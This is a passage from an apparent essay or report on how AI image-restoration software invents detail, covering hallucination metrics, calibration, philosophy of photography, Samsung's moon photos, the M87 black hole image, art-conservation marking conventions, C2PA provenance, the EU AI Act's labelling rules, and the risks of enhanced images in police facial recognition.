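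No detector of this kind can identify extrinsic errors with certainty. If a 4 and a 9 produce the same recording and the software restores both as a 9, the detector receives the same recording and the same restoration in each case. It must give the same result for both, which is wrong for one of them. It can still learn what sort of detail restoration programs tend to invent.

For the *Hallucination Score*, researchers give GPT-4o the small picture, the restoration and the original, with instructions to rate hallucination from 1 (severe) to 5 (none) and not to count blur.

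Ryou and colleagues break the judgement into questions. A model that handles images and text writes short questions and answers about the original, such as "What number is on the door?" and "8". It computes how probable the same answer is given each picture. If "8" has a probability of 0.9 given the original and 0.1 given the restoration, the question contributes ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the score before averaging. Questions written from the restoration reverse the comparison to detect added details. The full procedure takes 101 seconds per pair of images. A small network trained to imitate it takes 17 milliseconds and agrees slightly better with human raters.

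| Method | What counts as an error | Needs ground truth | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhadra and colleagues, measurement map | Conflict with the recorded data | No | No test with raters |
| Bhadra and colleagues, null-space map | Wrong infill from the prior | Yes | No test with raters |
| *HalluGen* detector | Intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination | No | Ranks 73% of pairs correctly, using people's labels |
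| *Hallucination Score* | Implausible or visibly anomalous detail | Yes | Correlation of 0.54 with the average of 11 raters |
| Ryou and colleagues, full procedure | Lost, altered or unsupported content | Yes | Correlation of 0.62 with the average of about 20 raters per image |

The two correlations come from different pictures and raters. Ryou and colleagues compared the two methods directly on their own pictures, with the same model as judge, and got correlations of 0.54 with the instructions from *Hallucination Score* and 0.62 with questions. Most of the agreement came from questions about objects, scenes and text. Questions about colour, edges and texture alone reached only 0.20, so the score matches people's judgement much better for a changed sign than for a changed fabric weave.

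The definitions also differ on blur. On one set of photographs, *Hallucination Score* gave interpolation 4.67 out of 5 and the generative program SeeSR 2.99. Ryou and colleagues also count lost content, and on their scale, where lower is better, interpolation scored 0.99 and the generative program VOSR 1.02. A buyer comparing two programs could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which definition the seller used.

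When a picture shows an unknown car, nobody has the original to check it against. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure how ambiguous the recording is, which doesn't require the true scene. They take a large collection of realistic scenes, degrade each one, keep those that match the recording to within the noise, and find the two that differ most. If a program's output is realistic and consistent with the recording, it can't contain a false detail larger than the true maximum difference. But a limited collection can underestimate that difference. If every cloth in the collection starts with a dark thread, the measured ambiguity is zero, even though a cloth starting with a light thread would fit equally well.

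### Data consistency and calibration

Data consistency is a reasonable minimum to demand of a restoration, because one that contradicts the recorded data has discarded evidence. But a restoration can pass this test and still be false, as when PULSE turned a small picture of Barack Obama into a white face. Inside the patches that *HalluGen* altered to plant errors, extrinsic hallucinations disagreed with the recorded data half as much as ordinary restorations did (0.003 against 0.006), so choosing by data consistency would have favored the hallucinations. Their error against the true scan was nearly twice as large (0.041 against 0.022).

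The check also depends on the forward model. If an investigator assumes that a camera was out of focus when it was moving, a picture of the true scene may fail the check. Software that closely follows a faulty recording can also reproduce its errors, which is how all three methods came to draw false structure in the simulated brain scans.

A calibrated program gives each restored detail a probability, and these probabilities match how often the details are correct. Testing calibration requires many restorations whose originals are known. If a program gives 200 restored digits a probability of 90 per cent each, about 180 should be correct. If only 150 are, the program is overconfident. A program can guess and still be calibrated, as long as it gives each guess a suitable probability.

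But a program can be calibrated without using the recording. If 60 per cent of striped cloths start with a dark thread, a program that always outputs "dark, 60 per cent" is perfectly calibrated. A program can also be calibrated on average but do badly for one group. Suppose it reports 90 per cent confidence every time and is right for 98 of 100 adults but only 10 of 20 children. It is then right for 108 of 120 people, exactly 90 per cent, even though it is right for only half of the children.

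Many restoration programs produce only a picture, without probabilities. Comparing repeated runs gives a rough substitute for those probabilities, but Iagaru and colleagues warn that a hallucination may then look like a confident finding if the generator produces pictures unlike real ones.

### Whether the detail depends on the scene

Philosophers of photography have long discussed a similar problem. Walton (1984) argued in *Transparent Pictures* that people literally see objects through photographs, as they do through mirrors and telescopes. One reason is that a photograph depends on its object regardless of what the photographer believes. In an example from the philosopher Catharine Abell, if a mountain had been different, a photograph of it would have differed too, but a painting of it would have differed only if the painter had noticed the change.

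Wilson explains in *Photography* that Walton was defending a causal connection with the object, which even a fuzzy, badly exposed snapshot can provide. By that standard, a blurred face from a security camera can be a better link to the person than the sharp face that software makes from it.

The same idea applies to restored detail. For example, one image of cloth might have pixel values of 0, 200, 0, 200, and another might have 200, 0, 200, 0.

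1. Both cloths leave the same recording, an average of 100.
2. The software learns about the cloth only from that recording. Its prior is the same whichever cloth was there.
3. It therefore returns the same restoration for both or, if it draws at random, the same odds of each answer.
4. To observe a detail, a camera must produce a record that would probably have been different if the detail had been different.
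5. The restored position of the stripes would have been the same, or equally likely, with either cloth. So the camera did not observe it, even if the restoration is right.

Noise complicates the first premise, because two recordings are seldom identical to the last digit. A program could try to respond to tiny differences between them, but this can make it unstable. According to *The troublesome kernel* (2020), this happens when a method accurately recovers two scenes whose difference lies close to the null space, and some inputs then produce false positives and false negatives.

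The second premise fails if the software has another source of information about the scene. Extra frames from the same camera can distinguish between scenes that would look the same in a single frame. A typed description also adds information, but any detail that comes from it depends on what the user believes about the scene.

Dependence is also a matter of degree. Its measure is the ratio of how probable the recording is with one scene to how probable it is with the other. A ratio of 1 means that the recording gives no evidence about which scene was there. In the earlier example of blurred cats restored as dogs, the recording was twice as probable with a cat as with a dog, so the restored picture showed a dog when the evidence from the camera favoured a cat.

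This is also why a restored image can't be judged reliable or unreliable as a whole. Whether it can answer a question depends on whether the original recording distinguishes between scenes that would give different answers. In a blurred traffic photograph, for example, a car may look different from a van, while a number plate ending in 3 looks exactly the same as one ending in 8. The restored photograph can then be good evidence of the type of vehicle but no evidence of the last digit.

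### Replies to Walton

In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton considers Edwin Martin's objection to his account, that footprints and seismograph traces are made just as mechanically as photographs, yet nobody sees a foot through a footprint. Restoration software is also mechanical, so a mechanical process alone doesn't show that a detail was observed.

Walton had also required that the mistakes people make with a picture resemble those they make when looking at the object itself. Someone looking at a house may mistake it for a barn, whereas someone reading about a house may misread the word as "horse". This condition gives little protection against false infill, because restoration errors, such as turning a blurred 4 into a 9, are often the sort people make when looking.

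Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, deny that people see through photographs. A photograph of a carnation stays the same as its owner walks about, so it carries no information about where the flower is in relation to the viewer. But they accept that photographs carry information about how things look. They compare this to a thermometer, which carries information about its own room because its reading would change if that room became warmer. It carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms happen to be the same temperature. Likewise, an invented eyebrow that happens to match the real one carries no information about it.

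*Generative AI and photographic transparency* (Magnus, 2023) describes a less obvious kind of dependence. Magnus asked an image generator for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln. If Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, Magnus argues, the generated nose would have been different, because the generator learned from photographs of him. The image therefore depends on Lincoln, although no camera was pointing at him when the software made it. Magnus distinguishes such images from photographs by how they go wrong. When he misspelled Lincoln's name, the result no longer looked much like him.

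Applied to restored images, his example shows that a detail can depend on the object without depending on the particular exposure. The detail may come from older photographs of the object and provide no information about the moment the restored photograph was taken.

### A good prior as evidence

A defender of learned priors could object that this undervalues them. Every image of an undersampled scene depends on assumptions, so refusing a learned prior means using a cruder one. Priors can also be more reliable than sensors. If a smudge covers the third character of an English word that otherwise reads "qu_en", a reader can restore the "e" with near certainty, although the scanner recorded nothing of it. A faint trace that let the reader identify the letter correctly 80 per cent of the time would be weaker evidence. In the simulated brain scans, the learned prior also made smaller errors on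 adult images than the methods that had learned from no other scans. In Bayes' rule, a prior and a measurement both change the odds. On this view, knowledge of how brains usually look is evidence like any other, and ignoring it makes the restoration less accurate.

Such a prior is evidence about a class, not about the individual in the picture. Suppose 95 per cent of the dogs in a town wear collars, and software restores a blurred dog with a collar because most dogs have one. The collar is probably right, but the software would have drawn it even if this dog had lost its own, so the restored picture adds nothing to the statistic.

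A viewer who counts the same statistic twice will be overconfident in a restored image. An investigator who knows that 95 per cent of the town's dogs wear collars starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a collar. If she treats the restored picture as independent evidence that is right 95 per cent of the time, she multiplies by 19 again and gets 361 to 1, or 99.7 per cent. The correct figure is still 95 per cent, because the restoration added the collar on the basis of the same statistic. The errors also fall entirely on the dogs without collars, and an unusual feature is often the reason for examining a picture.

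A prior can also describe an individual rather than a class, however. If it comes from photographs of the same dog taken an hour earlier, it is evidence about that dog, though it can't show whether the collar has come off since. A thermometer reading also depends on past measurements, because someone had to calibrate the thermometer, but unlike the prior, it responds to the room's current temperature.

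### What people take the picture to be

Whether restored detail is a fair inference or a fabrication can depend on the image's caption. A museum that labels a restored face "one possible reconstruction" makes a weaker claim than a police force that releases the same image as a photograph of the suspect.

Cohen and Meskin argue that people trust a photograph partly because they recognise it as one and believe that photographs generally carry information about how things look. They don't extend the same trust to a portrait unless they know how the artist made it. A realistic restoration looks like a photograph, so viewers are likely to trust it as they would a photograph.

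Handmade pictures can still be trusted. Cohen and Meskin suggest that drawings in bird guides may have value as evidence because readers recognise them as a reliable type of picture. Restored images could be trusted in a similar way if viewers could recognise them and knew how often they were right.

However, presenting a restored image honestly doesn't make its details correct. A single label for the whole picture also leaves viewers to guess which parts the software supplied. Uncertainty maps are meant to solve this second problem.

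### Colour in a digital camera

Currie (2011), in *Photography, aesthetics of*, notes that digital manipulation makes it harder to distinguish photographs from handmade images. Even an unedited digital photograph contains many colour values that the camera did not record. In almost every digital camera, each light sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. Software estimates the other two from neighbouring sensors. A 12-megapixel colour photograph has 36 million colour values, of which the sensors recorded 12 million and software estimated 24 million.

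Few people would call it fabrication when a camera fills in missing colour values, because the result depends on what the sensors recorded. A lens spreads each point of light over several sensors, and most coloured areas cover many more. If a red jumper had been blue, thousands of sensors would have recorded different values. The prior, that colours usually change together at the edges of objects, is needed only for the fine detail.

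With very fine patterns, the same method can fail completely. In the common Bayer layout, rows of green and red sensors alternate with rows of blue and green ones, so every red sensor lies in an even column and every blue one in an odd column. If a perfectly sharp image of a cloth has vertical stripes one sensor wide, white on the odd columns and black on the even ones, every red sensor records black. Every sensor would record the same value if the white stripes were blue-green instead, so any colour the software gives the stripes comes from its prior. Fine fabrics sometimes show coloured bands in real photographs for this reason.

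A camera's colours can therefore be good evidence about a jumper but poor evidence about a single thread in it. The two cases hardly differ in how honestly they are presented, because nobody labels either as infill. People accept this infill because its errors are usually small and rarely affect the question they are asking.

### Samsung's moon photographs

In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested the detailed moon pictures that Samsung's phones produced. The user shrank a photograph of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a monitor in a dark room and photographed the screen with a Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone's picture showed surface detail that was missing from the image on the screen. In another test, the user put a grey square over part of the blurred Moon and a second one on the black background beside it. The phone added moon-like texture to the square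 on the Moon but not to the other.

Samsung explained that its software recognises the Moon, combines several frames and then enhances detail with a model trained on pictures of the Moon. The company said it did not lay a stored image over the photograph, and that owners could switch the feature off.

Combining frames is legitimate under the dependence criterion, because each frame records the scene again. Averaging ten frames reduces random noise by a factor of about three. But no number of frames could recover craters from a screen that didn't show them. The craters came from the prior, whether the software pasted them from a file or generated them with a trained network.

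The argument that a prior describes only a class is weaker here, because the training pictures show the same Moon. It keeps nearly the same face towards the Earth, so a crater that the software adds may well be real. As with Magnus's Lincoln, the detail comes from earlier photographs of the object rather than from the new exposure. The phone drew lunar texture even when the grey square changed the scene.

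Data consistency doesn't show whether detail was inferred or fabricated, since fine texture can average out to the blurred patch the camera recorded. The software might even be well calibrated for photographs of the real Moon, where the familiar features are almost always present, so the result may be an accurate picture of what the Moon looks like. But it is useless for checking whether a new crater has appeared, because the software would probably draw the old surface. Much of the dispute was about presentation, since owners who believed the lens had captured the craters had a reason to object even if every crater was in the right place.

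### The black hole in M87

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published the first image of a black hole in April 2019, with no earlier photograph to learn from. It had linked radio telescopes around the world to observe the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of telescopes measures only certain spatial frequencies of the image, and the available pairs missed most frequencies. The researchers therefore needed priors to choose among the images that fitted the data.

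The imaging specialists first worked in four separate teams to avoid influencing one another. Two teams used an established method that builds the image from points of light, and two searched for images that fitted the data and met conditions such as smoothness. All four obtained a ring that was brighter at the bottom. Their agreement was useful, but separate teams can share an assumption or be misled by the same gap in the data.

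The collaboration then tested three imaging programs on synthetic data. It simulated what the telescopes would have recorded from a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs, tried tens of thousands of combinations of settings, and kept those that reproduced all four shapes well. This directly tested whether the images depended on the source, so that the programs would have shown a disc if M87 had contained one. A program that turned everything into a ring would have failed. The test could cover only the shapes the researchers thought of, and it assumed that their simulation of the telescopes was right.

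In 2022 Miyoshi, Kato and Makino reanalysed the public data and found a bright core with knots and a jet, but no ring. They argued that the ring was an artefact of gaps in the telescope coverage and of the narrow field of view that the collaboration had allowed. The collaboration rejected their analysis as flawed, and other independent groups recovered a ring from the same data. The collaboration observed M87 again in 2018 with an additional telescope in Greenland and, in results published in 2024, found a ring of the same size whose brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. This is better evidence for the ring than another restoration of the old data, because a false ring might not appear in a new recording with different coverage.

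The evidence is weaker for finer features. In 2023 Medeiros and colleagues reconstructed the 2017 data with a prior learned from about 30,000 simulated images of black holes. Their ring had almost the same diameter as the original but was at most half as thick. The thickness therefore depends much more on the simulations than the diameter does, and no telescope has yet recorded a black hole sharply enough to check the simulations.

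## Showing viewers what was inferred

A restorer who fills a hole in a fresco and a programmer who writes inpainting software both have to decide whether viewers should be able to see the repair. An undetectable repair makes the painting look whole, but viewers will credit the artist with the restorer's guess. Before digital images existed, art restorers and editors of ancient texts dealt with this by filling gaps in ways that people could recognise.

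### Hatching, new stone and brackets

Cesare Brandi, who directed the Istituto Centrale del Restauro in Rome, developed hatched retouching, or tratteggio, in the 1940s for frescoes damaged by wartime bombs. Kim Muir describes the technique in a 2009 review in Metzger's *Inpainting*, a chapter of an online handbook for conservators. The restorer fills a gap in the image with thin vertical strokes of different colours until it roughly matches the surroundings at a normal viewing distance. Anyone who steps closer can see the strokes and tell that the paint is not original.

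The effect depends on the limits of eyesight. People with normal vision can distinguish at most about 30 pairs of light and dark lines per degree of their field of view. Strokes that repeat every millimetre therefore merge when seen from about 1.7 metres away, or from closer if their colours are similar.

Restorers in Florence later adapted the method for gaps they could not fill without inventing detail. They follow the original forms with their strokes if the surrounding paint shows what is missing, and otherwise fill the gap with strokes of a neutral colour taken from the whole painting, without drawing any shapes. They first used the neutral version on Cimabue's *Crucifixion*, after the flood of 1966 destroyed parts of the face and body of Christ.

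In *Tratteggio retouch and its derivatives as an image reintegration solution*, Grenda describes restoring a damaged 1932 Polish film poster that had hand-drawn lettering. Polish curators knew of no other copy, so Grenda rejected a full reconstruction as "a kind of confabulation". In a computer mock-up, flat patches of colour left distracting breaks in the lettering. Grenda chose hatching, which made the image look complete from a few steps away but remained obvious up close.

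The Venice Charter (1964), an international statement of principles for restoring monuments, has a stricter rule for buildings. Restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and any indispensable further work must look modern. Replacements for missing parts must fit in with the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that they do not falsify the evidence.

Editors of inscriptions and papyri mark missing text with brackets, following conventions that scholars agreed on at Leiden in 1931. If a stone breaks off after CAES and the editor is confident of the rest, the editor prints CAES[AR]. If the editor knows only that two letters are missing, the editor prints CAES[..], with one dot for each missing letter. A dot under a letter means the traces on the stone could belong to more than one letter. Readers can therefore tell what the stone preserves from what the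 editor supplied, which matters more now that software also proposes missing letters.

All these conventions mark the inferred part itself and leave the original recoverable. A reader can ignore the bracketed letters, and a conservator can remove the hatching, since modern practice calls for retouching materials that come off easily. Brackets also survive copying because they are part of the text. Hatching survives only in a sharp enough photograph, because shrinking the photograph blends the strokes into the colour they imitate.

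### More than one answer

A restored photograph usually has no equivalent of the brackets editors put around words they have supplied. The simplest substitute is to show the original image beside the restoration, enlarged without smoothing so that viewers can see how few pixels it had. This comparison made it obvious that PULSE had turned a pixelated photo of Barack Obama into a white man's face. But viewers who don't know what the subject looks like can tell only that the software added a great deal, not which details are wrong.

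Showing several restorations helps viewers see which details are infill, but only if there are enough restorations. Suppose one in five of the scenes consistent with the recording has a scar on the cheek, and a program draws restorations at random in those proportions. Each restoration has an 80 per cent chance of showing no scar, so the chance that none of them shows one is 33 per cent for five restorations, 11 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for twenty. A viewer who sees five restorations without a scar could easily conclude that the recording had ruled one out.

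In *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, Noa Cohen, Manor and colleagues (2023) proposed showing viewers restorations that differ in meaningful ways instead of random draws. This makes rare possibilities easier to notice but hides how rare they are. Viewers who see one scarred face and one smooth face may assume the two are equally likely unless a caption gives the actual odds.

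Exploration tools like Bahat and Michaeli's editor let users look for alternatives. After each change, the tool has to make the image consistent with the recorded data again, which takes simple arithmetic when there is no noise. Suppose the camera recorded an average of 100 across four pixels and the user draws stripes of 60, 180, 60, 180. Their average is 120, so the tool subtracts 20 from every pixel and returns 40, 160, 40, 160. The stripes keep their contrast, and their average matches the recording again.

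Such a tool is most useful for trying to prove oneself wrong. If an investigator can turn the last digit of a number plate into either a 3 or an 8 without making the picture look unnatural, the recording doesn't show which it was. An investigator who tries only the 3 and sees that it fits has learned very little, because the tool can produce any picture consistent with the recording, including the one the investigator hopes for.

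### Intervals with a guarantee

Software can also attach a range to each pixel, for example "between 100 and 140". These ranges are often too narrow, and conformal prediction corrects them using images with known originals that the program did not see in training. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), a paper on measuring 3D shapes with projected stripes, clearly explains how to do this with any rough measure of uncertainty, such as how much several networks disagree.

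Suppose the program gives each pixel a value and a rough uncertainty, and we want ranges that contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

1. Take nine pixels from different held-out images and divide each pixel's actual error by its rough uncertainty. Say the results are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0.
2. Take the largest, 2.0, as the multiplier.
3. For a new pixel with a value of 120 and a rough uncertainty of 10, report 120 ± 20, or 100 to 140. For one with an uncertainty of 3, report 114 to 126.

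The new pixel's ratio is unknown, but if its image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It is the largest only one time in ten, so the range contains the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds even if the program estimates its uncertainty poorly. Poor estimates only make the ranges wide, or too wide for some pixels and too narrow for others.

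Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, applied this idea to scans that record only part of the usual data. They trained two networks to predict how far the true value might lie above or below each reconstructed pixel, then tested these ranges on 689 held-out brain scans. The ranges were too narrow, and more so when more of the image had to be inferred. To contain enough of the true values, they had to be multiplied by at least 1.31 when the scanner took half the usual measurements and by at least 1.87 when it took a tenth.

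The calibrated ranges also tended to be wider where the errors were larger. On new brain scans with a quarter of the usual measurements, the correlation between the width of a pixel's range and its actual error was 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a simpler method that predicts the size of the error directly. On knee scans, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.24. However, a single multiplier for the whole image is crude, and *QUTCC* (2025) proposes a calibration that varies across the image, which makes the ranges narrower.

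These guarantees depend on the new images resembling the calibration images. A guarantee based on a multiplier set with scans of adult brains does not cover scans of children's brains, and nobody can calibrate a program for a damaged security camera with shrunken copies of good photographs.

A coverage guarantee can hold even when the picture contains a false object. In a picture of 10,000 pixels, 90 per cent coverage allows 1,000 true values to fall outside their ranges. A false object in a five-by-five patch accounts for only 25 of these, so coverage can still be 99.75 per cent. *Single Image Inpainting and Super-Resolution with Simultaneous Uncertainty Guarantees* (2025) avoids this problem by giving ranges that hold for all pixels at once. However, the user must supply a limit on how complicated the true image can be, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low.

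Ranges for separate pixels also leave out how pixels vary together. Each pixel in the striped cloth is either 0 or 200, so its range must be 0 to 200. These four ranges would also fit a plain grey cloth, so they don't show that the cloth had stripes.

A viewer usually wants to know whether an object is there or what a number is. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) argues that ranges for groups of pixels or for attributes of the image do not directly measure how errors affect a task such as classification. Researchers can instead put a calibrated range on the result of the task, as *CUTE-MRI* (2025) does for a clinical measurement taken from the scan. For a blurred digit on a number plate, a program could return a set of candidates that contains the right digit 90 per cent of the time. The set "3 or 8" is much more useful to an investigator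 than a sharp 3 with a range on each pixel.

A coloured map of uncertain areas comes closest to tratteggio, and Cohen and colleagues mention masks that highlight such areas with statistical guarantees. But software normally stores the map as a separate image, so it is lost when someone copies only the restored picture.

### Records attached to the file

In 1961 Philip Hendy, director of the National Gallery in London, argued for filling losses in paintings invisibly and publishing the paintings' true condition elsewhere, such as in a catalogue. Provenance metadata works the same way for digital images. The picture looks seamless, and a record attached to the file shows how it was made.

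The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021. Cameras and editing programs can support it.

1. It writes a list of statements about the picture, such as which device took it and which edits followed.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image data, and adds it to the list.
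3. It signs the list with a secret cryptographic key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner.
4. When another program edits the picture, it adds a new signed list that refers to the earlier version.

Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature. A match shows that the picture has not changed since the key's owner signed it, but not that the statements are true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found that a Z6III camera could sign a picture it had not taken.

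C2PA records can use a list of source categories from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news. Several of these categories are relevant to restored images.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Digital capture | A picture that a camera took of a real scene |
| Computational capture | Several frames of a real scene combined into one picture |
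| Algorithmic enhancement | Small corrections by software, such as removing noise |
| Edited with generative AI | A real picture with generated parts, such as an inpainted gap |
| Created with generative AI | A picture made by a model trained on other images |

An inpainted gap is clearly synthesis rather than enhancement, but the distinction is less clear for a restoration program, which may redraw every pixel and change most of them only slightly. The categories also describe how an image was changed, regardless of whether the result is accurate. Noise removal that turns an 8 into a 3 could be labeled enhancement, while a generated patch of sky that happens to be right counts as generative AI. The C2PA standard allows a program to list the regions it changed, which would be more like the brackets around an editor's insertions in a text, but a program that redraws the whole frame would have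 to list the entire picture.

The question now arises in everyday phone photography. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in August 2025, offers zoom of up to 100 times and uses a diffusion model on the phone to add detail at the highest settings. Its longest lens magnifies about five times, so at 100 times the picture comes from about 120,000 of the camera's 48 million light sensors, or one in 400. If the saved image has 12 million pixels, that is 100 pixels for each light sensor used. Even if the phone combines several frames, much of the fine detail has to come from the model's prior.

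The phone attaches a C2PA record to every picture from its camera app, including those made without generative AI, and the record notes any AI editing. The phone also keeps the version without generated detail. Google has said that the zoom avoids redrawing people. Keeping the original is probably the most useful of these measures, since the owner can compare the two versions without understanding metadata. But a screenshot of the zoomed picture contains neither the record nor the original, and many websites strip metadata from uploads.

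### The European Union's marking rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these marks compulsory. Providers of software that generates or manipulates images must make the output detectable and mark it in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026. Content published before the rules began needs no retroactive label, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

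The law exempts software that assists with "standard editing", and also software that doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission (2026) gives examples in its July guidelines.

| Marking not required | Marking required |
|---|---|
| Removing noise, or sharpening for clarity | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects in a way that changes the meaning |
| "Pixel filling" to change the picture's shape or make it clearer | Replacing a face or changing it substantially |
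| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing a person's skin colour |
| Technical reconstruction inside medical devices | Combining images in a way that misrepresents people or events |

These examples cover much of what restoration software does, but they are hard to apply to infill. Sharpening a house number for clarity is exempt, but if the sharpened number is wrong, its meaning has changed. Nobody can tell whether it is wrong without the original, and the provider has to decide whether to mark the image before anyone compares the two. Standard editing also "does not involve generating new content", so a generative zoom could fall under the rule even if its purpose is clarity.

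The treatment of colour is especially awkward. Colouring is on the exempt list and changing someone's skin colour is not, but software that colours an old portrait has to guess the sitter's skin tone. The law firm Covington reported that an earlier Commission draft would have required marking for colourised black-and-white pictures.

A marked picture may look no different to the viewer. The law requires providers to offer a way to detect the mark, but viewers have to check the picture themselves, and the result only has to show that AI generated or manipulated the picture, not which parts. The European Commission says that providers don't have to keep a full history of the content, so the recorded original can be lost. Software that the law authorises for investigating crimes is exempt from marking, though courts have their own disclosure rules.

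People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a newspaper printed a suspect's face with invented features, the image might meet this definition. Someone who restored the same face and posted it for purely personal reasons would not have to label it.

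A voluntary code of practice sets out practical steps for both duties. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing helps a company demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the EU's AI Board have approved the code as adequate. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are equally adequate, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

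### Whether labels change what people believe

The case for disclosure is that viewers who know how a picture was made can decide how far to trust it. Some evidence supports this. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed provenance records to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records often made participants doubt deceptive pictures and videos, particularly when the records revealed a composite. But incomplete or invalid records led some participants to disbelieve honest media.

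A restored photograph usually mixes recorded and invented detail, so a label that lowers trust in the whole image isn't much help. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, in which an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in both true and false news headlines. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. If restored photographs work the same way, a general AI label would make viewers slightly more doubtful of both the recorded shape of a car and the invented last digit of its number plate.

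The strongest evidence against relying on disclosure comes from *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026). In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people, participants watched a deepfake video of someone admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some received a specific warning beforehand that the video was fake. Most of those warned still relied on the video when they judged the person, including many who said they believed the warning. A picture may therefore still influence viewers who believe its label.

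Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for text in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or unlabelled. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants who saw a label believed it. The study is weaker evidence about pictures, because a good argument remains good whoever wrote it and participants may have been reasonable to ignore the label, whereas an invented scar has no value as evidence once the viewer knows that no camera recorded it.

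Marking some pictures can also affect how people see the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others alone. People were willing to share 16.1 per cent of the false headlines with warnings and 36.2 per cent of those without. In a group that saw no warnings, the figure was 29.8 per cent. People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. Article 50 could have the same effect on exempt restorations if viewers come to expect a mark on every picture that AI has changed. Recording the origin of every photograph, as the Pixel does, reduces that risk.

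These experiments tested labels on whole deepfakes, composites and texts. They didn't test restorations with a few false details, or marks on the inferred part itself, so they are poor evidence against such marks. A viewer who sees hatching over one digit doesn't have to remember a warning or work out what it applies to.

The art historian Millard Meiss wrote of damaged paintings in 1963 that "mere knowledge of what is authentic and what is added is not sufficient", because in his experience the two merged in the viewer's mind. Clark and Lewandowsky's results suggest that he was at least partly right. Baker and Kanade had expected enlarged faces to make viewers more confident, and a caption added afterwards may not undo that confidence.

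Yale University's art gallery applied the objection strictly between 1951 and 1972, when its conservators stripped old repairs from about 150 early Italian paintings and left most of the losses bare. Muir reports that critics widely attacked the campaign for applying one rule to very different works. The Florentine restorers' neutral hatching is a better model for software, because it leaves out only the detail that would have to be invented. A program could sharpen the outline of a car, which the recording supports, and leave the last digit of its number plate as a grey patch labelled "3 or 8".

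## Enhanced images in police work and in court

Police can use an enhanced image to find a suspect, ask the public for help or prove a case at trial. A wrong lead does little damage if officers check it against other evidence and drop it. If police show the wrong face in a public appeal, it is much harder to withdraw once thousands of people have shared it, and a wrong detail in a trial exhibit may help convict someone.

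### Searching for a face

A facial recognition search usually starts with a still from a camera. The software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with lists computed from mugshots, and returns the most similar mugshots in ranked order. A human examiner then decides whether any of them could be the person in the still.

Guidance published in January 2026 on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, warns against relying on sharpening a poor still before the search. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* gives the example of a face from a security camera. A search with the original still returned the right man's mugshot among the candidates, with a low score. After generative software had enlarged and sharpened the face, his mugshot did not appear at all. The software had changed the shape of his mouth and added detail and colour around his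 mouth and eyes.

One example can't show how often this happens. According to the guidance, enhancement may also bring a true match onto the list, and there is no known research on how widely investigators use such tools with facial recognition. But the example is consistent with the 2018 tests on real surveillance faces, in which super-resolution often made automatic recognition slightly worse.

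The guidance also warns that an enhanced face may produce high match scores for the wrong people. A generator such as GFP-GAN, which uses a network trained to make portraits, adds clear features where the camera recorded a blur. Someone in the database who happens to have those features can then look like a strong match.

Examiners must compare each candidate with the original image, never with the enhanced one. Otherwise they might count an eyebrow as a point of resemblance when the software drew it.

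However, the rule can't correct errors in the search. Suppose a blurred still fits one adult in 1,000, and the police search a million mugshots, one of which shows the culprit. About 1,000 people in the database fit the still. If the police pick one of them because of invented eyebrows, comparing the mugshot with the original won't rule that person out, and the chance that they have found the culprit is only about one in 1,000. The examiner also never sees the culprit's mugshot if it has dropped off the list.

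Later evidence therefore has to be independent of the enhanced face, as a fingerprint or a phone record is. A witness's choice of the suspect from a set of photographs may not be independent, because the software selected the suspect for looking like the person in the still, and the same resemblance could lead the witness to pick an innocent person.

### Leads that leave no record

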